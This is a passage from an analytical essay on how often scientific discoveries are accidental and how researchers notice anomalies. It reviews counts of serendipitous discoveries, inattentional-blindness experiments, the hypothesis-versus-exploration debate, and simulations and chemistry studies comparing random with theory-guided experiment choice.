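Only pulsars fit the claim well. Fleming's culture plates were standard equipment, and the instrument at Halley had been measuring ozone for decades before a change in the atmosphere produced the ozone hole. These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so they are no guide to the typical delay, but they do show that a suitable tool isn't enough for a discovery.

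One could defend the claim by defining tools to include new methods of analysis, such as the single-pulse search that found the first fast radio burst. But most discoveries involve some new technique, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample under a definition this broad.

The study also concludes that new methods help predict discoveries whether or not anyone calls them serendipitous. If so, new tools explain why both kinds of discovery became possible when they did, but not why only some came as a surprise. For a laboratory that wants to find unexpected things, this suggests spending money on new instruments as well as on repeating experiments with old ones, though it doesn't show how to notice what the instruments record.

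### Papers that stray from their grants

The highest figures come from American medical research. Since 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, has sorted its grants into categories such as diseases, conditions and research areas. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) asked how often a grant in one category leads to a paper in another. They matched 90,962 grants to their papers, producing about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

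The NIH doesn't categorize papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program to do it. The program learned from 90% of the grant summaries which words go with which categories, and they tested it on the other 10%. Then it assigned categories to the papers' summaries. They called a category unexpected if the paper had it and the grant didn't.

In 70% of pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some categories overlap heavily, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so Aslan and colleagues grouped similar ones into 32 clusters, which reduced the figure to 58%. To estimate the effect of the program's mistakes, they randomly removed unexpected categories at the rate the program wrongly assigned them. This lowered the figures to 66% before grouping and 55% after. However, the error rates come from grant summaries, and the program may make more mistakes on papers, which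 serve a different purpose.

To check the method by hand, two experts assigned standard disease codes to 38 grants and one paper from each, without knowing which grant went with which paper. The program had found an unexpected disease category in 19 of the 38 pairs. The experts agreed on 18 of those 19, and found an unexpected disease in four of the other 19. Overall, they agreed with the program on 33 of the 38 pairs, or 87%. This is good evidence that the program detects changes of subject, though 38 pairs are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

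A paper on a different subject from the grant that funded it is not necessarily a surprise. Diabetes often damages the kidneys, so a diabetes grant may well pay for a paper on kidney disease that the researchers had planned. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators or others in the field. An anomaly can also fall in the same category as the planned research. Penzias and Wilson set out to measure radio waves from the sky, and that was also the subject of their paper.

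Departing from a grant's subject isn't a sign of a breakthrough either. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, their main figures changed by at most 1.4%. If such departures were a common route to major discoveries, they should have been noticeably more frequent among the most cited papers.

Most papers also stayed partly within the subject of their grant. Only 13% of grant-paper pairs had no category in common, or 11% after grouping. Unexpected categories were less likely when the NIH had given the grant more categories, because fewer were left to be unexpected. Each extra category lowered the chance of an unexpected one by nearly two percentage points.

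Policymakers have argued since the 1940s about whether directing research towards particular goals prevents useful surprises. Some NIH grants are awarded in response to a call for work on a narrowly defined problem, while for others the researchers choose the problem. Papers from the targeted grants were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category. The difference fell to about three points after allowing for the type of grant. It is small, and targeting may not have caused it, but it doesn't support the idea that targeting narrows research.

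Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors, had reached similar figures in 2014 by comparing the diseases NIH institutes fund research on with the results of their grants. Mark McKenna's review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, reports that 50–60% of papers fell outside the main disease area and that nearly half of drugs could be traced to a grant in a different area. McKenna cautions that some of these differences may only reflect where researchers could get money.

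### What range is defensible?

| Count | What was counted | Test for "unexpected" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campanario | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | Author mentions serendipity | 8% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Over 3,000 researchers surveyed | Researchers' own answers | 17% |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 marketed drugs | Accident in one of four histories | 6%, or 24% with relatives |
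| *Predictable serendipity* | Over 750 major discoveries | Reported serendipitous moment | About 17% |
| Aslan and colleagues | 1.25 million grant-paper pairs | Category absent from the grant | 58–70% |

The last row measures changes of subject, so it shouldn't be averaged with the others. The remaining rows all measure roughly what share of successes have a recorded accident in their history. Their figures fall between 5% and 25%, including the corrected ones for drugs, and the best single guess is probably about one in six. That guess rests mainly on *Predictable serendipity*, because it samples many fields and counts each discovery once.

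The true share of accidental discoveries could be higher than the recorded share. If the Citation Classics commentaries left out as many accidents as they mentioned, the 8% would become 17%. The same correction would turn one in six into one in three. Hindsight can also inflate the recorded share, because an accident improves a story. If Root-Bernstein is right about penicillin, Fleming's lucky plate is an example. Since nobody knows the size of either error, a precise figure would be misleading.

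Even if one in three major discoveries depended on a reported accident, most would not have. Surprises are common enough that a laboratory would miss a lot by ignoring them, but these counts don't support relying on surprises for most of its discoveries. The counts also leave out surprises that led to no discovery.

### Unusual combinations and impact

Other studies examine whether unusual work is more successful. In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, Shi and Evans (2019) analyzed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents, and measured how improbable each was given earlier publications. The final version appeared as *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023).

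They described each paper by its subject keywords (its content) and the journals it cites (its context). Their model uses earlier papers to estimate how strongly each keyword belongs to each of a set of hidden topics. To score a combination of keywords, it multiplies their values for each topic, adds the products and takes the negative logarithm. A higher score means a less likely combination.

In an invented example with two topics, "insulin" and "blood sugar" both have values of 0.9 for the first topic and 0.1 for the second, while "tooth enamel" has 0.1 and 0.9. Pairing insulin with blood sugar gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a novelty score of 0.2. Pairing insulin with tooth enamel gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a score of 1.7.

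Most research turned out to be very predictable. The model rated keyword combinations from real biomedical papers as more likely than random combinations 98% of the time. Yet the improbable papers were the most likely to be hits, which Shi and Evans defined as papers in the top 10% for citations among those published in the same year. Biomedical papers with the most unusual content were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most unusual context were four times as likely. Papers that were extreme in both were about five times as likely, so roughly half of them were hits.

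Papers whose authors had moved furthest from their own field, judged by where they published, were 3.5 times as likely to be hits. This effect was stronger than that of a varied career or a mixed team. Outsiders may do better because they bring different expectations and notice things that a field's own members overlook, but the data can't rule out other explanations, such as outsiders needing an unusually strong result to get into an unfamiliar journal.

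Nobel Prize-winning papers followed a different pattern. They contained very unusual combinations of content, but the mix of journals they cited was less unusual than average. *Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers across all fields, similarly found that the papers with the most impact drew mainly on very conventional combinations of earlier work, with a few unusual ones added. Such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited.

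These results bear on mild optimization because the novelty score roughly measures how improbable a project is under the base distribution of ordinary research. Even if the best results come from improbable projects, a system that stays close to ordinary behaviour could still produce them. The most novel 1% of papers are part of what ordinary researchers publish, so a system that imitated those researchers would produce such papers at the same rate, and a quantilizer could produce them more often if its scoring favoured them. The data don't cover projects so strange that no researcher would try them.

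An unusual combination isn't necessarily a surprise to the people who made it. It can come from a chemist who deliberately tries a physicist's method or from a pathologist who unexpectedly finds bacteria in the stomach. The keywords describe the finished paper, so they don't distinguish a bold plan from an unexpected result. Citations measure attention, which an important discovery may not get for years.

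The databases also contain only published work. Suppose half of ordinary projects lead to a paper and 10% of those papers are hits, so 5% of the projects produce a hit. If only 10% of the most improbable projects lead to a paper and half of those papers are hits, their success rate is also 5%. Someone choosing which project to start would then have the same chance of a hit with either kind, even though the most improbable published papers are five times as likely to be hits.

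## Whether people notice what they do not expect

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the weekly meetings of molecular biology laboratories, where researchers discussed their results before anyone knew which ones would matter. The recordings captured some of the surprises that counts of discoveries leave out. Other psychologists have shown people something odd and counted how many noticed it.

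### Surprises at laboratory meetings

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed twelve of the meetings, four from each of three leading laboratories at an American university. The scientists in these laboratories were studying how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses. Their 165 experiments produced 417 results, more than half of which contradicted their predictions.

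| What happened | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Researchers discussed the result | 417 |
| It contradicted their prediction | 223 |
| They followed it up | 154 |
| It happened again | 84 |
| They then gave a theoretical explanation | 51 |

That is about 19 contradicted predictions per meeting, or roughly 900 a year for a laboratory that met every week. Few of them can have been anomalies as important as X-rays. Many of the experiments tested new methods, which often don't work the first time.

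The researchers first blamed a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%), and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. In interviews after the meetings, they said they knew how often experiments go wrong. They seem to have been right to be suspicious, because 70 of the 154 results they followed up did not recur.

In the study by Fugelsang and colleagues, researchers became more likely to explain an unexpected result by theory when it recurred. They did so in 51 cases and still blamed the method in 33. Blaming the method can be reasonable even then, since some faults produce the same error repeatedly, as OPERA's loose cable did. Fugelsang and colleagues did not record whether the researchers' conclusions were correct.

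The researchers never followed up the other 69 unexpected results. About a third of the results they pursued led to a theoretical explanation, so at the same rate the other 69 would have led to about 23 more. The number is probably lower, because the researchers presumably pursued the most promising results.

In his earlier accounts of the laboratories, Dunbar describes two other things that made researchers take a result seriously. They usually looked for a fault after one odd result, but a series of related ones led them to look for a common explanation. Colleagues also helped by proposing explanations that the person who ran the experiment hadn't considered, and groups with varied backgrounds were better at this than groups of similar specialists. Agre's old professor helped him in this way by suggesting that the unwanted protein might be a channel.

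### Testing students on unexpected results

Baker (1994) noted in *How Scientists Reason* that many psychology experiments had found that people ignore results that conflict with their hypotheses, but much other work had found that they focus on such results.

Fugelsang and colleagues tried to reproduce the laboratory pattern with 32 students and an invented drug. The students read that a red pill should make people happier, that it had no direct link to happiness, or that nobody knew what was in it. They then looked at 40 patients one at a time and, after every ten, rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. Patients on the red pill were happy more often than patients on a blue pill, by 70 percentage points in the strong version of the data and 30 in the weak version. Each student worked through all six combinations of description and data.

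Students rated the pill 2.0 points higher on strong data than on weak data when the theory made it plausible, but only 1.3 points higher when the theory made it implausible, so they gave the same evidence less weight in the second case. After 40 patients, the theory's effect on this gap was no longer statistically significant, though with so few students a small effect could easily have remained.

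The students were also quicker to accept that an expected effect was missing than to accept an effect they had been told not to expect. Many famous cases of serendipity involved the harder task of accepting an unexpected effect, as when Röntgen saw a screen glow although nothing should have reached it.

Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, describes another of Dunbar's experiments, in which people ran simulated experiments to discover how some genes control others. The results contradicted their initial hypothesis. Some people kept looking for evidence to support it, and none of them found the real mechanism. Others set out to explain the unexpected results, and they tended to succeed. But people chose their own goals, so those who changed goal may simply have been better at the task.

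### Playing cards and lung scans

*On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, describes the classic experiment on noticing the unexpected. They showed playing cards to 28 students, each card first for a hundredth of a second and then for longer until the student named it correctly. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades.

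Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal playing card and 114 to recognize a trick card, whose color was wrong for its suit. Even when they saw a trick card for a full second, they failed to identify it about one time in ten. Nearly all of them at some point confidently mistook a trick card for a normal one, for example by calling a black three of hearts the three of spades. Some also compromised and described a red spade as purple or brown. Once they had recognized one trick card, they recognized later ones much faster.

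The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used this experiment as a model of scientific discovery in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The comparison has limits, because researchers can usually look at a photographic plate for as long as they like, and anyone who could study the card that way would soon see what was wrong.

More time doesn't always help people notice the unexpected if they are busy with something else. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to see something unexpected but fully visible while focusing on another task.

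In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts are better at noticing what they do not expect. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

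All 25 people without medical training missed it too. The four people who noticed the gorilla were all radiologists, but there would be about a one in 20 chance of that if training made no difference, so the experiment is only weak evidence that expertise helped people notice it. Training clearly helped the radiologists find nodules, and National Geographic argued that expert radiologists are useful because of this narrow focus on nodules.

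Later studies used the same idea with other participants and images. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review that Simons co-wrote, describes an online survey by de Cassai and colleagues in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees assessed a chest X-ray containing a gorilla's head. Only 34 (4.9%) reported it, and experience made little difference. However, the survey only asked for comments on the case, so some people may have seen the gorilla and not mentioned it. In another study, 51 chiropractic students looked at X-rays that included three gorillas of different contrast, and between 10% and 20% of the students noticed any given gorilla.

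People miss unexpected things that matter, as well as irrelevant ones such as a gorilla in a lung scan. Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for nodules in chest scans, one of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 missed the breast mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better.

An experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, also in the review, provides the clearest evidence that the task itself is responsible. They showed surgeons and trainees a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Only 3 of the 39 viewers who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of each group noticed a stray suture in the centre, so the demanding task mainly made people miss things outside the area they were watching.

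### A gorilla in the data

The unexpected object in these experiments was in plain view, whereas a researcher with a spreadsheet has to decide to look. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented data set with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. If a student plotted steps against body mass index, the points formed a picture of a gorilla waving.

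Half the students received three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and were also asked what else they could conclude. The other students were asked only what they concluded from the data. According to the blog post *Gorillas in the midst of data* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2021), 9 of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 who had them.

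Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Of the students without hypotheses, 64% found it, compared with 26% of the other group, so they were about two and a half times as likely to find it.

The result is also fragile. If the hypotheses made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one fewer student without a hypothesis had found the gorilla, that figure would have been nearly 8%. Yanai and Lercher excluded another 11 students from the comparison because they never started or soon gave up. No one seems to have published an independent replication with people, although researchers have since tried similar tests on language models.

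Even if the effect is real, it has more than one possible explanation. Students could test all three hypotheses without drawing a graph, and many who were given them never drew one. They may have been too focused on the hypotheses to explore, as Yanai and Lercher think, or they may have put their effort into three extra questions and then stopped. Giving the group without hypotheses three unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

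### Do hypotheses help or hinder?

Yanai and Lercher concluded that a hypothesis can blind a researcher to other things in the data, and recommended spending time exploring data without one. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) replied that nobody can do this, because someone has to choose what to measure, which graph to draw and which pattern is interesting, and each choice reflects an expectation. They compared exploring data to fishing, where the choice of net depends on what one hopes to catch.

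They also objected to the experiment itself. A meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest, and discoveries are rarely as easy to recognize as a gorilla. Experimenters who hide something and then distract people are using a magician's method, so it is no surprise that people miss what was hidden. The radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if someone had told them to look for anything unusual.

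Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answered that the gorilla was only a way to record whether students had plotted their data. They had used hypotheses as a distraction deliberately, because they wanted to test whether hypotheses are distracting. The gorilla was also relevant to the students' task. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, another blog post on the study, points out that data shaped like a gorilla make any analysis of correlations invalid. A student who calculated the correlation between steps and body mass index without noticing the shape therefore gave a meaningless answer to the question they were concentrating on.

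The objection that everyone recognizes a gorilla is harder to answer. The experiment shows that people with a narrow task are less likely to look, but it does not show that people who look without a hypothesis will recognize something unfamiliar. Yanai and Lercher accepted in their original article that a researcher may need to understand a field deeply to see that a pattern is surprising.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "hypothesis" means. Yanai and Lercher use the word for an idea that someone sets out to test, and call everything else background knowledge. Felin and colleagues include hunches, expectations and the assumptions built into statistical tools. Under that broad definition, nobody can work without a hypothesis, but it is still unclear whether testing a particular one makes people miss other things.

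Both sides cited the same discovery. In 1979 a team studying the heart's natural pacemaker measured an electric current so odd that they called it the "funny" current. They had taken it for a flow of potassium, but it later turned out to come from a different kind of channel that lets sodium through. Yanai and Lercher argued that nobody had set out to test whether the current was funny, so the data came before the idea.

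One of Felin's co-authors, Denis Noble, had worked on the heart's rhythm with members of that team. In *Data bias* (2021), he and the others replied that the team had been extending an existing model of the heartbeat, which predicted that the current would reverse at a certain voltage, but it didn't. Many other currents in the body behave this way and nobody finds them odd, so the measurement was surprising only to someone who knew the model.

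Felin and colleagues make the stronger argument about this example. Bruner and Postman's cards show the same thing, because a red six of spades looks normal to someone who has never played cards. But the example doesn't count against Yanai and Lercher's main claim, because the team were already measuring the current that turned out to be strange. Their hypothesis gave them a reason to look at it. Researchers with a hypothesis are more likely to miss an anomaly elsewhere in the data.

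A later experiment by Yanai and Lercher suggests that an expectation can also help people see a hidden pattern. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* (2021), they showed 171 computer science students a graph of invented data on wealth and happiness, coloured by age group. Across the whole graph, richer people were less happy, but within each age group they were happier. The overall trend was negative only because older people were both richer and less happy.

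Before seeing the graph, 119 students said they expected wealth and happiness to rise together. Of these, 42 (35%) concluded from the graph that wealth leads to happiness, compared with 7 of the 52 (13%) who expected the opposite. Yanai and Lercher present this as evidence of bias. They may be right, since some students could have answered from their prior beliefs without studying the graph. But the students whose belief matched the hidden pattern were also the most likely to report it. Most students who expected a positive link still said the data didn't show one, so expectations alone did not determine their answers.

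The two positions become compatible if noticing has two steps. Someone must first examine the odd result and then realize that it is odd:

chance of noticing = chance of examining it × chance of recognizing it once examined

People with a narrow task are less likely to examine a stray result, but those who know the field well are more likely to recognize an anomaly when they examine one. Suppose a specialist testing one hypothesis examines 20% of the stray results in a data set and would recognize half of the real anomalies among them. She would notice 10% of all the anomalies. A beginner who explores freely might examine 60% of the stray results but recognize only 5% of the anomalies among them, and so notice 3% overall. If the specialist also explored freely, she would notice 30%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why exploring without a hypothesis does not make up for a lack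 of knowledge.

The radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla complicate this account, because they all knew what a gorilla looks like, yet a narrow task seems to have stopped them from recognizing it. Someone can therefore look directly at a result without examining it.

### What a good recognizer would need

A recognizer needs detailed expectations, but it can't flag every result that contradicts them. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, more than half of all results did. Researchers followed up 154 of these unexpected results and arrived at 51 theoretical explanations, about one for every three attempts, which is worthwhile when a follow-up takes a few days. They filtered the results by repeating the experiment, so a good recognizer needs easy ways to do that.

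A laboratory needs time to look at results outside its current task. All the students would have seen the gorilla in Yanai and Lercher's data if they had plotted the data before testing anything. A laboratory can also make searching for known kinds of anomaly part of the job. Radiologists, for example, learn to look for problems unrelated to the reason for the scan, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. Many of their findings turn out to need no treatment, so the searching also causes unnecessary worry and medical care.

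Telling people what to look for can greatly reduce how much they miss. Hults and colleagues cite a study by Garg and colleagues of brain scans from 60 patients known to have lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients, or 7.5%. Even if two routine readers made completely independent mistakes, both would miss the lesions in about 12% of patients. But nobody can tell people to look for a phenomenon that is still unknown.

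Hiring unusually alert people may not help a research group notice anomalies. Simons and colleagues combined 74 samples from 38 articles and found little connection between standard measures of mental ability and noticing unexpected objects. The evidence on expertise is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees, so experience may help when the unexpected object is relevant to the job. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals, to whom the same object might not be unexpected. This agrees with what Dunbar saw when colleagues from different backgrounds discussed a result.

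### How far the tests resemble research

Experimenters know in advance which object people ought to notice. Real data, as Felin and colleagues point out, contain endless things that nobody remarks on, and nearly all of them are rightly ignored. The gorilla experiments also don't penalize false alarms, so a participant who reported every smudge on every scan would get a perfect score.

People in these experiments usually worked alone, had one chance to notice and gained nothing by noticing. Researchers can return to a result months later, and Bell recognized the scruff on her charts only because she remembered seeing it before. The experiments may exaggerate how often a scientist would permanently miss something obvious. They probably also make recognition look too easy, since anyone who sees the gorilla knows what it is, while Penzias and Wilson spent a year with their excess noise and still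 didn't know what it was.

Dunbar's recordings come from real research, but they include only results that someone raised at a meeting. If a researcher put an odd result aside, as Goodspeed and Jennings did with their photographic plate, and never mentioned it, the result would not be among the 223 surprises.

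## Choosing experiments broadly or at random

An experiment has to produce an anomaly before anyone can recognize it. Kelner and Dulbecco discovered the effect of daylight on irradiated bacteria only because they varied the lighting. A laboratory looking for surprises therefore has to decide how widely to vary its experiments and how much to rely on theory when choosing them. Researchers have compared these options in simulations and in chemistry laboratories. The drug industry's search for antibiotics in soil also shows the effects of sampling the same way for decades.

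### A simulated community of scientists

Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman make a case for choosing experiments at random in *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, published in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. They simulated a group of scientists investigating an invented world. Because they had built the world, they could check how close each theory came to the truth, which nobody can do in real research.

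The model works like this:

1. **The hidden truth.** The world is a large set of possible observations, each made up of many numbers. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) gives the example of an alien species with a height, a weight and a brain size. The observations form several clusters, each dense in the middle and thinner towards the edge. Statisticians call this a mixture of Gaussians.
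2. **Experiments.** At each step, one of the simulated scientists, or agents, chooses where to look and records what it finds there.
3. **Theories.** Each agent's theory is a small autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It can do this only if it has picked up regularities. If tall aliens are always heavy, for example, one number can stand for both height and weight.
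4. **Communication.** Agents share their observations and theories with each other, as scientists do in journals and at conferences.
5. **Scoring.** Each theory gets two scores, one for how well it rebuilds the data the agents collected and one for how well it rebuilds a representative sample of the whole truth.

Dubova and her colleagues compared seven ways of choosing experiments in about 9,060 runs of 300 experiments each. Agents could choose at random, or look for observations that would confirm their theory or falsify it. They could also run "crucial experiments" where two theories disagreed, or seek novelty by looking far from anything they had already observed.

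Agents who chose experiments at random produced the best theories. Those who let theory guide them ended up with theories that fitted their own data better but described the truth less accurately. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a blog post about an earlier draft, stresses that the agents could not have detected this themselves, and Dubova calls the result an illusion of progress. For example, if the aliens come in five types and a group of agents studies only two, its theory may describe those two almost perfectly and fail on the other three, and the group could not tell from its own records.

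Looking for confirmation would understandably narrow the data, but it is more surprising that trying to falsify a theory didn't help. This is probably because an agent can only predict where its theory will fail from the failures it has already seen, so it keeps testing in the same area and misses failures elsewhere.

### What the simulation leaves out

Real search spaces are vast, but the chance that random experiments succeed depends on what fraction of the space contains something worth finding, not on its total size. If that fraction is 1%, 300 random experiments have a 95% chance of finding at least one such thing. If it is one in a million, the chance is 0.03%.

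The fraction of random experiments that succeed tends to shrink as the number of variables grows. Suppose a reaction works only when each of 15 variables is in the correct half of its range. Then one random experiment in 32,768 will work on average, and the chance of finding a success in 300 experiments is less than 1%. A chemist who could see partial progress might settle the variables one at a time in about 30 experiments. But this method can fail when variables interact, because the best temperature at one acidity may be wrong at another.

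The simulation also favors random choice because every experiment returns a usable observation. In a laboratory, most random combinations of chemicals do nothing. A blank result helps someone mapping where reactions work, but it is of little use to someone who needs one remarkable reaction.

The scoring matters even more, because it rewards a theory for describing the whole world fairly well, which favours broad coverage. In a world with 10,000 equally weighted conditions, one of which produces something extraordinary, a theory could miss that one, be right about the rest and still score almost perfectly. A set of 300 random experiments would have only a 3% chance of including it. The simulation is therefore evidence that random sampling gives a better general picture, but much weaker evidence that it leads to breakthroughs.

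A better general picture can still help people notice anomalies. According to the Santa Fe Institute, agents with narrow data were less likely to come across observations that challenged their theories. The agents who chose experiments at random still had theories for interpreting the results. *Taking theory more seriously in psychological science*, another blog post, argues that taking a theory seriously directs attention to where it fails.

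### A second simulation

Scientists rarely use autoencoders as theories. *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with simpler theories and more realistic ground truths. Dubova was a co-author, so the check was not fully independent.

Musslick and colleagues took four established psychological models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed word and switch between tasks. Each model served as the truth and produced slightly noisy data. The theory was a logistic regression, a standard formula that predicts the probability of a response from the experimental conditions. Each run began with 10 evenly spaced experiments and then added 50 rounds of 10. At the end, they measured the theory's average error over every possible condition. They ran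 each combination of strategy and model 20 times, for 400 runs in all.

The table compares four strategies with random choice. Novelty chose conditions far from earlier ones, and "least confident" chose those where the theory's prediction was closest to 50/50. Model comparison chose conditions where the predictions of a theory with interactions between variables differed most from those of a theory without them. Falsification used a small neural network to predict where the theory would be most wrong. The table shows in how many of the four tasks each strategy did better or worse than random choice.

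| Strategy | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Least confident | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model comparison | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Falsification | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Random sampling was rarely beaten in Musslick and colleagues' simulation, where it won 8 of the 16 comparisons, tied 7 and lost one. They say it was more effective in a majority of cases, but 8 of 16 is only half. In both their simulation and Dubova's, choosing experiments to falsify a theory or compare two theories usually worked worse than choosing at random. Choosing experiments for their novelty did worse than random choice in Dubova's model but matched it in Musslick's.

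The sizes of the differences also favour random choice. Compared with random choice, model comparison raised the average error by 39% in the sorting task and 37% in task switching. Falsification did better than random choice only in the gambling task, where it lowered the average error by about 2%. Even that improvement means little, because the average squared error in that task was about 0.39 under every strategy, while a theory that always predicted a probability of one half would have had an error of at most 0.25.

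The explanation for these results is less certain. Musslick and colleagues think that random choice does well because it captures more of the variation in the data, and they cite a correlation of 0.51 between a theory's final error and the variance of the data it was based on. But this means that greater variance went with larger errors. The correlation probably reflects differences between the four tasks, since the gambling task had both the most varied data and the largest errors. The least-confident strategy also counts against the explanation, because in three tasks it collected results with about 90% less variance than random choice did, yet its theories were about as good.

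A different explanation is that the theories had a fixed form. When a strategy selects the most difficult cases, logistic regression can only adjust its parameters to fit them, which makes it less accurate elsewhere. In the task-switching runs, the errors under model comparison and falsification grew with every round of new data. A human scientist might abandon the formula and invent another. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits this step, which they consider the hardest part of finding a theory.

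The final test also covered every possible condition. Random choice drew its data from that same range, so the test resembled the random sample more than the data the other strategies collected.

### Random reactions in a real laboratory

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues at Haverford College tried choosing experiments at random with real materials. They studied crystals that form when metal oxides grow around an amine, a molecule built on a nitrogen atom. Changing the amine changes the crystal's structure, so you would expect chemists looking for new materials to try a wide range of amines.

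Chemists making crystals that contain amines tended to reuse the same ingredients and conditions. A public database listed 5,010 of these crystals, containing 415 different amines, but just 70 of the amines appeared in 79% of the crystals. The chemists' notebooks showed a similar pattern. Over three years, three students ran 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, a family of these crystals, and almost all were at pH 8, the acidity in the first published recipe.

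Habitually choosing popular amines can be sensible if they work better. To test whether they do, Jia and colleagues bought 55 amines, 27 popular and 28 rarely or never used. They planned ten reactions with each and carried out 548 in total, using a computer to pick the acidity and the amount of amine at random. They heated each mixture to 90 °C for a day and counted a reaction as a success if it grew crystals big enough for X-ray analysis. The students who scored the crystals didn't know which amines were popular.

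At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). With so few amines, chance could easily explain that gap, and the true success rate might even be about ten percentage points higher for the popular ones. Still, the experiment rules out an advantage large enough to justify ignoring most of the commercially available amines.

The chemists then trained one program on the students' reactions and another on the random ones, and tested how well each predicted the results of 110 new reactions with 11 amines that were in neither training set. Of the 110 reactions, 41 succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time.

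| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

When the two programs disagreed, the one trained on random reactions was right in 16 cases out of 23. But the 110 test reactions also had random conditions, so they resembled that program's training data. A further 100 reactions gave more mixed results. For two amines, each program predicted successes that the other didn't. The program trained on human choices was right about 16 of its 20, and the one trained on random reactions about 12 of its 20. For six other amines, only the program trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other didn't. Fewer than half of those predictions were correct, but at least one was correct for each of the six amines.

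Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, told Chemistry World that the results were interesting but not that surprising.

These reactions were less random than the word suggests. The computer was most likely to choose values near the published recipe and never went beyond limits that the chemists had set from what they knew about solubility and acidity. This was ordinary chemistry with a wider spread of conditions, close to what mild optimization would allow. In *Rolling the dice again*, Schrier and Norquist look back on the study they led and claim only that this way of sampling is better than relying on human habit, not that it is the best.

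Deliberately choosing varied experiments can also counter habit. In *Standardizing Substrate Selection*, Rana, Pflüger and colleagues (2024) used a program to map the molecules that industry uses, then picked a small, varied set to cover the map. This resembles the novelty strategy, which matched random choice in all four of Musslick's tasks.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias by itself. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 automated reactions, but most were difficult reactions that chemists had handed over after their own first attempts failed. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* still lists the lack of records of failed reactions among the main obstacles to training AI on chemistry.

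About 37% of the reactions in the Haverford test set worked. If success had depended only on the random conditions, ten attempts would have been enough to get a good crystal from nearly every amine, but four of the 11 amines never gave one. Trying more amines would probably have produced more new materials than trying each one more often.

### Accelerated serendipity

Jia and colleagues knew in advance that they wanted crystals. David MacMillan's group at Princeton used broad sampling to look for reactions that nobody had thought of.

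The idea came from MacMillan's doctoral research, which had depended on two unexpected reactions in six years, according to Princeton University's *Princeton technique puts chemistry breakthroughs on the fast track* (2011). At one reaction a day, that is about one in 1,100. He concluded that if his group ran that many reactions in a day, the odds would favour a discovery. If his rate were right, the chance would be about 63%, but two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The true figure could be anywhere from one in 300 to one in 9,000.

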